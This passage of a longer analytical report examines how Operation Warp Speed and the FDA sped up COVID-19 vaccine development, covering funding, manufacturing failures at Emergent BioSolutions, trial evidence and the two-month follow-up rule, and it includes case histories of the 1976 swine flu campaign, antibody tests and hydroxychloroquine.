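| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorization | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Altered cold virus | $1 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
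| AstraZeneca | Altered cold virus | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | None |

Sanofi and GSK fell behind first. Disappointing results from their combined phase 1 and 2 trial delayed large-scale production, and the companies had to begin another phase 2 trial in February 2021, when Americans were already receiving two other vaccines. Novavax's vaccine arrived too late for the first vaccination campaign. AstraZeneca never obtained US authorization, although the government had ordered 300 million doses.

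Paying for failures like these can still be cheaper than offering a prize. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two companies that each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with a 10 percent chance. Because of its lower odds, the second company will take part only for a prize of $10 billion. If the government must offer both companies the same prize, it would pay $6 billion on average, compared with $2 billion to cover both companies' costs.

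Under push funding, a company that can charge its costs to the government has less reason to control them and may pursue a project it privately expects to fail. D'Souza and colleagues cite a recommendation to cover about 85 percent of a company's costs and make the rest depend on success. Push funding also gave the government information, because the five companies that took development money let officials into their factories to watch for problems, whereas Pfizer's contract gave the government no such right.

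By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed roughly $13 billion, about $8.8 billion of it through "other transaction agreements", which let officials negotiate terms without following many of the usual procurement rules. These agreements sped up the paperwork but did not shorten testing. Commitments reached at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, and a Reuters report carried by Rappler in January 2022 put the total at more than $30 billion. The later figures include many more doses, so they do not measure the cost of developing the first vaccines.

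### Making vaccines before the results were in

Building or converting a factory can take months or years, and in 2020 the companies did this during the trials instead of waiting for approval. Five of the six had started commercial-scale production by January 2021, and Pfizer could ship doses within days of its authorization. Pfizer used its own money to manufacture before authorization, while the government took on much of the financial risk for the other companies.

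Companies around the world were competing for the same materials. Staff at one factory told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually arrived within a week. The government responded by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets federal agencies put priority ratings on contracts. Suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones if that is necessary to deliver the rated orders on time. By December 2020, officials had rated 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. They also sped up visas for foreign technicians and requested 16 military staff to work in quality control at two plants. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories.

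Most of the companies said the ratings helped, but giving one buyer priority delays others. By the spring of 2021, officials had information that rated orders were starting to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages. Even if it was, the ratings put some of the burden of the faster timetable on patients with other illnesses, who had no say in the decision.

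Even with this help, companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the programme's goal of 300 million. Craven (2021), in *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal*, treats this as a missed deadline, but the programme had officially promised only the "initial doses" by January and gave no date for the last. In May 2020, Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year, which the trade publication BioCentury called too optimistic by an order of magnitude. That summer, he and a colleague wrote of 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, in an article excerpted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*.

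By that last standard the programme probably succeeded. Companies had released 226 million doses by 29 March 2021 and were adding about 24 million a week. At that rate they would have passed 300 million in late April. The programme sped up development more than it sped up the expansion of production, which still depended on scarce materials, trained workers and factories that took time to reach full output.

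### Contamination at Emergent BioSolutions

The worst manufacturing failure happened at a plant in Baltimore. Emergent BioSolutions, which makes drugs under contract for other companies, had agreed to produce the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines there. The government awarded Emergent $628 million on 24 May 2020, nine days after it announced Operation Warp Speed.

Officials already had reason to worry about the plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, found that the health department's biomedical research agency had reported a "failure of quality systems" there on 1 April. An FDA inspection the same month found poorly trained employees and weak barriers against contamination. On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the company ready for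 commercial operations, but production began in late July. The report is partisan and blames the Trump administration, but it quotes extensively from the companies' emails and from inspection records.

In October and November Emergent had to abandon or reject seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because of microbial contamination. In March 2021 tests revealed that a batch of Janssen's vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. The government halted production in April and let the plant restart that summer. By the subcommittee's count, quality failures led to the destruction of about 240 million doses made before the halt, and another 60 million expired in quarantine. A further 90 million were lost after the restart. In August 2022 the subcommittee's press release *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135...* (2022) added 135 million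 more, bringing the total to over 525 million. Emergent had received $330 million by the time the government ended the contract.

At-risk manufacturing accepts that doses will be wasted if a vaccine fails, but Emergent spoiled doses of a vaccine that worked. In its hurry, the programme had paid a supplier whose faults were already documented.

At-risk manufacturing is safe only if inspectors can still reject the product after the government has paid for it. No contaminated doses from Emergent's plant reached the public, according to McKnight's Senior Living, and the FDA cleared about 180 million doses after testing them. But a consultant hired by Emergent said that in February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags that marked two containers as suspect. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, told investigators that the agency had given Emergent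 some leniency and had been wrong to rely on the company's experience.

### Overlapped trials and borrowed data

Companies also saved time on the clinical trials themselves. One told GAO that its review of phase 2 data before starting phase 3, which might normally take six months, took three weeks in 2020. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before they finished phase 1. They already had their first safety results by then, which made the overlap less risky, and a phase 1 trial can continue to follow its volunteers long after those results.

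The FDA also worked faster. According to D'Souza and colleagues, it moved staff to vaccine work, examined trial data as they arrived and, in one case, produced guidance for companies in two weeks instead of the usual year. None of these changes required the agency to accept weaker data. A shorter review leaves less time to notice a problem, and the audits did not measure whether anyone missed one.

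Animal studies normally come before human trials to protect the volunteers. At least half of the companies began phase 1 without having completed certain animal studies of safety and effectiveness. Some ran the studies alongside the human trials, and a few studies were still unfinished in January 2021, when the vaccines concerned had reached late-stage trials. The public still benefited from the results of the human trials, but the first volunteers took a risk that finishing the animal studies first would have reduced.

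One of the companies that borrowed data from related vaccines had more than 10 earlier toxicology studies, none of which had raised a safety concern, and decided that it did not need a separate study for COVID-19. The FDA's June 2020 guidance allowed such borrowing where the law and the science permitted it. The case for borrowing is fairly strong for side effects that come from the shared technology, but weaker for the immune response, which depends on the particular protein and can differ from one vaccine to the next.

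Some companies also relied on animal studies that did not follow good laboratory practice, the federal rules meant to ensure reliable data. One said it could not find enough laboratory capacity at the required biosafety level. To save time, another company chose a dose that volunteers tolerated and that seemed most likely to work, rather than finding the lowest effective dose. It acknowledged that people might receive more vaccine than they needed. A slower programme could have filled the gaps these choices left, though neither choice meant that a vaccine was unsafe.

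### The research that came first

Much of the work that fills a typical ten-year vaccine timeline was already complete when the programme began. It is therefore a little misleading to say, as D'Souza and colleagues do, that the programme cut ten years to ten months. Over the previous decade, publicly funded scientists had studied the biology of coronaviruses, found ways to deliver mRNA into cells and learned to stabilize the kind of protein a vaccine needs. In October 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. All six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their technologies had helped with steps they would normally have had to carry out for each new vaccine.

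No amount of money in May 2020 could have bought the knowledge behind the COVID-19 vaccines in time. During the Second World War, an American programme produced a licensed flu vaccine in less than two years, using methods that scientists had been developing since the 1930s. Crash programmes for anthrax and some other diseases failed in the same decade because researchers understood those diseases less well. Emergency spending seems to work best when scientists already know roughly what to build and how to test it.

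### Who carried the risk

The portfolio, the advance purchases and the early factory work mainly put money at risk. The government carried most of that risk, and Pfizer carried its own. These were the expensive parts of the programme, and none of them required the FDA to accept less evidence about a vaccine. Overlapping the trial phases did not reduce the evidence either. However, the Emergent contract showed that choosing a factory in haste could create new dangers.

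The unfinished animal studies, borrowed toxicology data, untested lower doses and shorter follow-up of trial volunteers before authorization all affected what was known about safety. These shortcuts cost the government almost nothing. Slaoui told a Pentagon writer that his team had worked out which parts of the process it could accelerate and which it should not (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*). The audits broadly support his account, but they do not show how many months each measure saved, so it is unclear from them whether the programme would have been nearly as fast without the shortcuts that affected safety evidence.

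## Clinical trials: what was known when the vaccines were authorized

When the FDA authorized the first two COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, most of what it knew about their effects on people came from two phase 3 trials. Each trial randomly assigned volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a saltwater placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who assessed their health knew who had received the vaccine, so hopes and fears about it could not easily bias the results.

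### The two phase 3 trials

Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people aged 16 or over between late July and mid-November 2020, mostly in the United States. Volunteers received two injections three weeks apart. The main endpoint, the outcome used to judge the vaccine, was COVID-19 that began at least seven days after the second injection in people with no sign of earlier infection. A case required at least one symptom, such as a fever or a new cough, and a positive laboratory test.

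Moderna enrolled 30,420 adults at 99 American sites. It gave two injections four weeks apart and counted cases from 14 days after the second. The FDA (2020) presented the Pfizer-BioNTech results in a briefing document for its outside advisers and did the same for Moderna's results a week later (FDA, 2020).

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers randomized | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
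| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
| Severe cases, vaccine and placebo | 1 and 9, counted from the first dose | 0 and 30, counted from 14 days after the second dose |
| Median follow-up after the second dose | 2 months | 7 weeks in the main safety data, 9 weeks in a later update |
| Serious adverse events, vaccine and placebo | 0.6% and 0.5% | 1.0% and 1.0% |

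Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years (one person-year is one person observed for a year), or 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years. The placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or 72.9 per 1,000. Vaccinated people therefore fell ill at about one-twentieth the rate of the placebo group, which is an efficacy of 95 percent.

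This result is based on 170 cases of Covid-19 among more than 36,000 people in the analysis. The precision of such an estimate depends largely on the number of cases, so a trial needs either many volunteers or a high rate of infection. In the autumn of 2020, infections were rising steeply in the United States. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect its cases. Part of the speed of 2020 therefore came from the severity of the epidemic, which no official or company could have arranged.

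The trials were less informative about particular groups. Among people aged 75 or over in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, all five cases occurred in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy was therefore 100 percent, but the interval ran from below zero to 100, so those five cases alone could not prove that the vaccine protected the very old. Moderna's estimate for people aged 65 or over was 86.4 percent, with an interval from 61.4 to 95.5. Older people had high priority for both vaccines, and the case for vaccinating them depended partly on the results in younger adults.

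Most volunteers had unpleasant but brief reactions. Among those asked to record their symptoms, about 63 percent reported fatigue after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 68.5 percent after Moderna's. Serious adverse events, such as death or hospitalization, were about equally common in the vaccine and placebo groups. Two people in Pfizer's vaccine group and four in its placebo group died, and the investigators attributed none of these deaths to the injections.

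### Harms too rare for the trials to reveal

If a vaccine harms a fraction p of the people who receive it, the chance that one person is unharmed is 1 − p, and the chance that all n people in a trial are unharmed is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). When nobody in the trial is harmed, statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that would give this result a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

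In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 21,720 people received the vaccine, so a harm that never appeared among them could still affect anywhere from no one to about 1 in 7,200 people. At that upper limit, there would be almost 14,000 cases among 100 million vaccinated people. Moderna's trial was smaller, and its upper limit is about 1 in 5,100. If both vaccines caused the same harm at the same rate, combining the two trials would lower the limit to about 1 in 12,300.

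The rule also assumes that researchers observe everyone for long enough. A median of two months means that about half the volunteers had been followed for at least two months after their second dose. In the main Pfizer-BioNTech safety group, that was around 9,400 vaccinated people, so the ceiling for a harm that takes two months to appear was closer to 1 in 3,100. The trial offered no direct evidence about harms that take a year to appear. The ceiling is also higher for a harm concentrated in one group. If only a tenth of the volunteers were young men, the ceiling for a harm confined to young men would be ten times the overall figure.

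The same arithmetic applies to AI testing. A model that behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs could still misbehave in about 1 in 1,000 uses, or more often if the tests don't resemble the way people will use it.

Illnesses that also occur without a vaccine are harder to interpret. Four people in Pfizer's vaccine group developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face, and nobody in the placebo group did. In Moderna's trial the numbers were three and one. If the vaccines had no effect, the chance of at least seven of those eight cases falling in the vaccine groups would be about 1 in 28. But reviewers were comparing many conditions, so a few such imbalances were likely to occur by chance. FDA staff noted that the four Pfizer cases were no more than they would expect in the general population. For Moderna, they concluded that they had too little information to tell whether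 the vaccine was responsible. Settling such questions would require data on many more people, which would come from monitoring the public.

### Duration, transmission and other gaps

Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's COVID-19 Vaccine Brings Gaps In Efficacy And Safety Data* lists uncertainties that the FDA presented to its advisers, including how long protection would last and whether vaccinated people could still pass on the virus. The main result counted only people with symptoms, so it left out anyone who caught the virus without feeling ill. The trials therefore could not rule out that a vaccine prevented illness but did little to stop the spread.

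Another worry was vaccine-enhanced disease, in which vaccination makes a later infection worse. Scientists had seen it in animals given experimental vaccines against two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. The split of severe cases between the vaccine and placebo groups was reassuring, because enhanced disease would have caused more of them in the vaccine group. But the problem might appear only as immunity faded, and few volunteers had been in the trials long enough for that to happen. The trials also provided little data on pregnant women, children or people with weakened immune systems, because the researchers had mostly left them out.

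Later results partly showed how long protection lasted. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) reported an efficacy of about 91 percent, with a gradual decline. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* gave a figure of 93.2 percent for Moderna's vaccine at a median of 5.3 months. Two months of data had therefore given a fairly good indication of efficacy over the first half-year.

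Authorization made longer placebo comparisons much harder. Once such an effective vaccine was available, researchers could not reasonably ask people to stay on placebo for the planned two years. Moderna ended the blinded part of its trial and offered the placebo group the vaccine. Researchers could still follow the volunteers, but they no longer had a randomized unvaccinated group for comparison. A later authorization would have preserved that comparison for longer, but the placebo group and the public would have waited longer for protection.

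### The FDA's guidance of June 2020

On 30 June 2020, the FDA published guidance for vaccine developers that began to set a higher standard than the "may be effective" required by law. It later reprinted the guidance in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing document for its advisory committee.

In a placebo-controlled trial, the estimated efficacy had to be at least 50 percent, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30 percent. The second condition prevents a small trial from passing by luck. With 5 cases in the vaccine group and 10 in the placebo group, the estimate would be about 50 percent, but the data would also be compatible with no protection. By a standard approximation, a trial with an estimate of exactly 50 percent would need roughly 150 cases to meet the second condition.

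Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* reported that naming a minimum efficacy for approval appeared to be new. The agency later dropped the minimum. Both vaccines exceeded it by so much that it made no difference to their authorization. It mattered more before the trial results, when nobody knew how well any of the candidates would work and a government desperate for good news might have accepted a vaccine that prevented a quarter of cases.

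The FDA also warned that an emergency use authorization (EUA) issued before the large trials were complete could make it harder to find out whether the vaccine worked. It wrote that an EUA might be appropriate once studies had demonstrated safety and effectiveness but before the agency had finished reviewing a full licence application. On this reading, an EUA would save the time spent on licence paperwork, but the trial would still have to come first.

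### The companies' pledge and the two-month rule

By September many people doubted that the FDA would keep to this. The agency had already given way, or appeared to, over two COVID-19 treatments, and President Trump was suggesting that a vaccine could arrive before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna, published a joint pledge to apply for authorization or approval only after a phase 3 trial, designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, had demonstrated safety and efficacy.

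The rival companies' public pledge not to ask a regulator for too much was unusual, but it did not specify how long they would observe volunteers. Its strength therefore depended on the FDA setting a demanding requirement and keeping it.

The FDA was then preparing more detailed guidance on EUAs, including a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, senior officials in the agency's vaccine office, explained the choice in an October 2020 medical journal article, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harms plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would leave some time to notice and examine them. Follow-up of that length would also show whether protection vanished soon after the first surge of antibodies, which peaks within about four weeks.

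Their colleague Peter Marks said the harms they had in mind included Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and inflammation of the spinal cord or blood vessels (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). He acknowledged that the rule was "not perfect" and that monitoring would have to continue after authorization.

Two months of follow-up was a compromise. For a licence, the FDA generally wants at least six months of follow-up for serious events, and Krause and Gruber accepted that one could argue for longer than two months because some of the technologies had never been used in a licensed vaccine. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing. The FDA officials weighed the case for a longer wait against long experience of when vaccine injuries appear, the urgency of the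 pandemic and the high efficacy they were demanding.

The rule also made an authorization before the election unlikely. Newspapers reported in September that the White House was reviewing the guidance, and on 5 October the New York Times reported that the White House had blocked it. The next morning the FDA posted the same advice in the briefing document for its October committee meeting, describing it as a summary of what it had already told individual companies. Hours later the FDA published the full guidance, according to *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020).

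Accounts of what had happened differ. In a report carried by KUNC (2020), two unnamed administration officials told NPR that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. But the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive attributed several weeks of delay to opposition within the administration. In August 2022 the Democratic staff of the House coronavirus subcommittee also found that the White House had stalled the guidance for weeks, and suggested that the election was the reason, according to WISH-TV's *Panel*. The staff drew on newly released documents and interviews with officials, including Commissioner Hahn, according to Axios' *House COVID panel documents Trump pressure campaign on FDA* (2022). Hahn told them that he had fully supported his scientists' guidance, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. The subcommittee's majority had a political interest in this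 account, but Hahn was Trump's own appointee, and the timing of the FDA's two publications on 6 October is hard to explain if nothing was holding up the guidance.

### "EUA plus" in practice

Under the October guidance, a company needed at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that demonstrated safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". It also had to provide safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people and show that each factory could make consistent batches. The FDA wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group so that it could check for enhanced disease, in which vaccination makes a later infection worse. Staff called this "EUA plus" because the authorization was legally an EUA but required evidence of efficacy close to what a licence requires. It mainly lacked the longer follow-up and additional manufacturing information needed for a licence.

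The FDA applied the follow-up rule with some flexibility. Marks had said on 5 October that a median follow-up of seven weeks instead of two months would not be a problem, because more data would arrive during the review. Moderna's application of 30 November had a median follow-up of seven weeks, and those data were the main basis for the FDA's safety review. On 7 December Moderna sent an update with a median of nine weeks. FDA staff checked the deaths, other serious events and most important findings in the update, but did not verify all of it as thoroughly as the earlier data. Moderna's vaccine thus met the two-month rule on data the agency had only partly verified. This probably made little difference, because the two sets of results were so similar.

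The FDA had promised that its advisory committee would discuss each vaccine in public before any authorization. On 10 December about two dozen outside experts debated the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on a livestream, a degree of openness that no other regulator matched, according to *US experts debate Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine in live event* (Ahmed, 2020). They voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC*). Some of those who voted no thought there was too little evidence on 16- and 17-year-olds. A week later the committee backed Moderna's vaccine, for adults only, by 20 to 0 with one abstention.

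On Friday 11 December, the day after the first vote, Trump complained on Twitter that the FDA was a "big, old, slow turtle". The Washington Post reported that his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had told Hahn to authorize the vaccine that day or submit his resignation. Hahn disputed the account and said the White House had encouraged him to keep working quickly. The FDA authorized the vaccine that evening, rather than the next morning as newspapers had expected. Even if the report was accurate, the threat came after staff had published their analysis and the committee had voted, so it could have hastened the authorization by some hours but could hardly have changed the evidence for it.

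### Who held the standard

Officials could have lowered the standard without breaking the law. The FDA's guidance is not binding, even on the FDA, and the health secretary could have taken back the authorization power delegated to the agency.

Lowering the FDA staff's standard would have been difficult because so many people knew it. The staff had already advised each company what to submit, so the companies would know the standard even if the published guidance was blocked. Krause and Gruber had also written that cutting the minimum follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility" of an authorization. If the administration had cut it, the staff's objections would have been on record, and the outside experts would probably have raised them on the livestream.

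The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner then on Pfizer's board, said that developers would follow the guidance because they needed the public to see the FDA endorse their vaccines. Even with protection from lawsuits, a company that sold a vaccine to healthy people on weak evidence could damage its reputation for years. Competition among several companies also helped, because one that applied early with thin data would have invited comparison with rivals that waited.

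The rule was also fairly easy for Pfizer and Moderna to follow. Their vaccines worked extremely well, and the two months of safety data arrived within weeks of the efficacy results. A company with a mediocre vaccine and little money might have pressed harder for an exception, giving the White House an ally. The events of 2020 show that the standard could survive pressure from politicians while the industry supported it, but not what would have happened if both had wanted it lowered.

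### The case for an earlier decision

Some critics thought the FDA had been too slow. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 by early December, and Britain authorized the same Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. Canada had also approved it before the FDA's advisory committee met.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November, and the FDA took three weeks to decide. It spent much of that time analyzing the trial data itself, in more detail than most regulators attempt, and preparing for the public meeting, which took place 20 days after the application. The British regulator had examined data as they came in and consulted its experts in private. Nothing suggests that the additional American checks uncovered a problem that the British had missed. The FDA could probably have held its meeting a week earlier without learning any less about the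 vaccine, though it could not have known this in advance.

The two-month rule may have delayed authorization more than the review did. Pfizer had originally planned to first analyze its results after 32 cases. If two of those had been in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group, the estimated efficacy would have been about 93 percent, with a lower bound above 70 percent, far above the FDA's minimum. The company dropped that early analysis after discussions with the agency, and by the time of its first analysis, in November, it had 94 cases. Trump accused the FDA and Pfizer of holding back good news until after the election. But under the two-month rule, an earlier efficacy result would not have let Pfizer apply sooner, because the safety data were not ready until the third week of November. With a one-month rule, Pfizer could perhaps have applied in late October or early November.

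The case for early authorization is strongest for people in nursing homes. Their risk of dying from COVID-19 that winter was high, and probably much higher than any likely risk from a side effect that had not appeared among thousands of volunteers. The FDA could have authorized the vaccine for the oldest people first and waited for more data before offering it to healthy young adults. But the trials provided the least evidence on the very old, and an early authorization for anyone might have led volunteers to leave ongoing trials.

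Supply would also have limited the benefit of authorizing the vaccine earlier. Pfizer had stockpiled only a few million doses before authorization, and an earlier decision would have delivered those sooner without speeding up production. Krause and Gruber's main argument for waiting was that a hasty decision could reduce public confidence in vaccines, a claim no clinical trial could test. Protecting that confidence may have justified a few weeks' delay, but the FDA chose to wait without publishing an estimate of how many deaths the delay would cause.

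## Case histories: emergency decisions that went wrong

The FDA asked far more of the December 2020 vaccines than the law required. Governments have been less careful in other emergencies, and in five cases later evidence shows where the trouble began. The earliest case came almost thirty years before Congress created the emergency use authorization.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 laboratories found a new flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base where one soldier had died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, it had spread to more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Officials also had little time. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), manufacturers had just finished the next winter's supply of vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters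 they needed for fertilized eggs, in which they grew the vaccine. That would have stopped production for several months. David Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar managed the programme under him. On 24 March President Gerald Ford accepted Sencer's recommendation and announced that the government would offer the vaccine to every American.

The vaccine itself had a fairly thorough review. Researchers began field trials in April with thousands of volunteers, more than for any earlier flu vaccine, while companies produced it in bulk. Several outside scientists had urged the planners to test two doses in children, but the planners had designed the whole campaign around one dose per person and left the test out. In June the results showed that single doses worked poorly in children, so the researchers had to run a second set of trials. When those ended in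 November, there was enough suitable vaccine for only about one child in twelve.

The more damaging shortcut was the early decision to vaccinate. Companies had to start production at once, but nobody needed to decide in March whether to inject 200 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by the next health secretary, counted this premature commitment among the programme's main failings. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, had urged Sencer to make the vaccine and hold it back unless the virus reappeared. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, argued for the same course in June. The CDC replied that a pandemic strain could spread across the country in less than two months, while most vaccination programmes would take two or three months and people would need another two weeks to develop antibodies. This objection was serious,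 but it rested partly on doubtful assumptions, such as that emergency clinics would close on Sundays.

No one had said what evidence would justify stopping, either. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official in charge, answered that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". There had been no new cases for months, and most specialists privately thought the danger was fading, but officials had no estimate of the probability to lower. By then the campaign had stalled because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims in August, and vaccination began on 1 October.

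More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disorder that the FDA's vaccine officials still had in mind in 2020. By January 1977 the CDC's monitoring suggested that the risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a similar estimate of ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would mean roughly 400 among 40 million people. The field trials could not have revealed this risk. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 volunteers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case caused by the vaccine.

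Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, before they knew whether the vaccine was responsible. With no swine flu to prevent, even a very small risk was too much. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, soon replaced Sencer.

Sencer and Millar argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to begin deserves serious debate. They are defending their own work, but their argument has some force, because a real pandemic would have made the side effect look trivial. It supports producing the vaccine more than it supports injecting it before the virus had reappeared. Neustadt and Fineberg were more critical, but they rejected the common belief that Ford had acted to win votes, and they thought history might judge the programme a qualified success. Among other things, it had built the monitoring system that detected the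 side effect.

### Antibody tests sold before review

Antibody tests were especially appealing during the test shortage of March 2020, because people who had recovered might be able to return safely to work. On 16 March the FDA let manufacturers check their own antibody tests, notify the agency and start selling them.

The antibody tests skipped independent review altogether. *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the National Academies' summary of a workshop held that October, reports that Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's centre for medical devices, acknowledged that poor tests had entered the market and had to be removed. He said some officials were wrongly promoting antibody tests at the time as a way to reopen the economy.

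Most of an antibody test's positive results can be wrong even when the test seems accurate. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus, and that a test detects 90 percent of past infections and correctly gives a negative result to 95 percent of everyone else. It will find 45 of the 50 people who were infected, but about 48 of the 950 who were not will also test positive, so more than half of the positive results will be wrong. When researchers at the University of California compared a dozen antibody tests that spring, the share of pre-pandemic blood samples that correctly tested negative ranged from 84.3 to 100 percent, depending on the test. At 84.3 percent, about 149 uninfected people in the example would test positive, and more than three-quarters of the positive results would be wrong. Someone who relied on such a result might have taken risks because they believed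 they were immune.

The FDA reversed the policy in two steps. On 4 May it told manufacturers to submit their data and apply for authorization, and set minimum accuracy levels close to those in the first example. In July it went back to judging every antibody test individually.

Shuren concluded that tests should not reach the market "sight unseen" and pointed to South Korea as a better model. Its government had helped companies prepare before the pandemic, gave them early access to patients' samples and had a central system for checking how well tests worked. It accepted emergency applications for only one month. This suggests that the United States could have had tests quickly without giving up the outside check, but only if it had built the laboratories and sample collections beforehand.

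### Hydroxychloroquine

No treatment had been shown to work against COVID-19 in March 2020, and hospitals were filling with dying patients. Hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine had acted against the virus in laboratory experiments. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* reports that President Trump promoted both drugs at a briefing on 19 March. Nine days later, the FDA issued an EUA at the request of BARDA, the health department's biomedical research agency. The EUA allowed doctors to give the drugs from the national stockpile to certain hospital patients who could not take part in a clinical trial.

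The FDA reviewed the drugs but accepted very weak evidence. The early human studies were small, had conflicting results, and mostly measured how soon the virus disappeared from the throat, not whether patients survived. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes a randomized trial with 30 patients, in which the virus had cleared after a week in 13 of the 15 who took hydroxychloroquine and 14 of the 15 who did not. Checks on manufacturing were also looser, and some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. Rick Bright, who led BARDA at the time, objected to this, and the FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the drugs, according to the Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

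Use of the drug spread far beyond trials. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* notes that in one group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City that March and April, 59 percent received hydroxychloroquine. The EUA was not the only cause, since doctors could already prescribe the drug for COVID-19 because it had full approval for malaria and some autoimmune diseases.

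The decisive evidence came from Britain's RECOVERY trial, which ran in 176 hospitals and began enrolling patients for its hydroxychloroquine comparison on 25 March, three days before the EUA. It randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs, and staff had to complete only one short online form about each patient's outcome. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported that 421 of 1,561 patients (27.0 percent) given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 790 of 3,155 (25.0 percent) on usual care. The ratio of the death rates was 1.09, with a 95 percent interval from 0.97 to 1.23, so the data were compatible with anything from a 3 percent reduction in the death rate to a 23 percent increase. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days. Dangerous heart rhythm disturbances, a widely feared side effect,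 were no more common among them.

The investigators stopped giving the drug on 5 June, about ten weeks after they started. On 15 June BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorization, and the FDA did so the same day. It said the drugs were "unlikely to be effective" against COVID-19 and cited serious heart problems and other side effects, according to CIDRAP's *FDA revokes emergency use for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*. BioCentury pointed out that the FDA had first raised safety concerns more than six weeks earlier.

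Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, defended the original decision at the National Academies workshop. She said that patients were dying, no other therapy was in sight, and the EUA covered only people who could not join a trial. These are fair points, but in practice patients could not join a trial if their local hospital was not running one. Researchers around the world registered almost 700 COVID-19 trials in the first quarter of 2020, about one in five of them on these two drugs, but Cavazzoni herself said that few of the pandemic's trials produced data a regulator could use. A large, simple American trial might have given more patients early access to the drug and shown sooner that it did not work.

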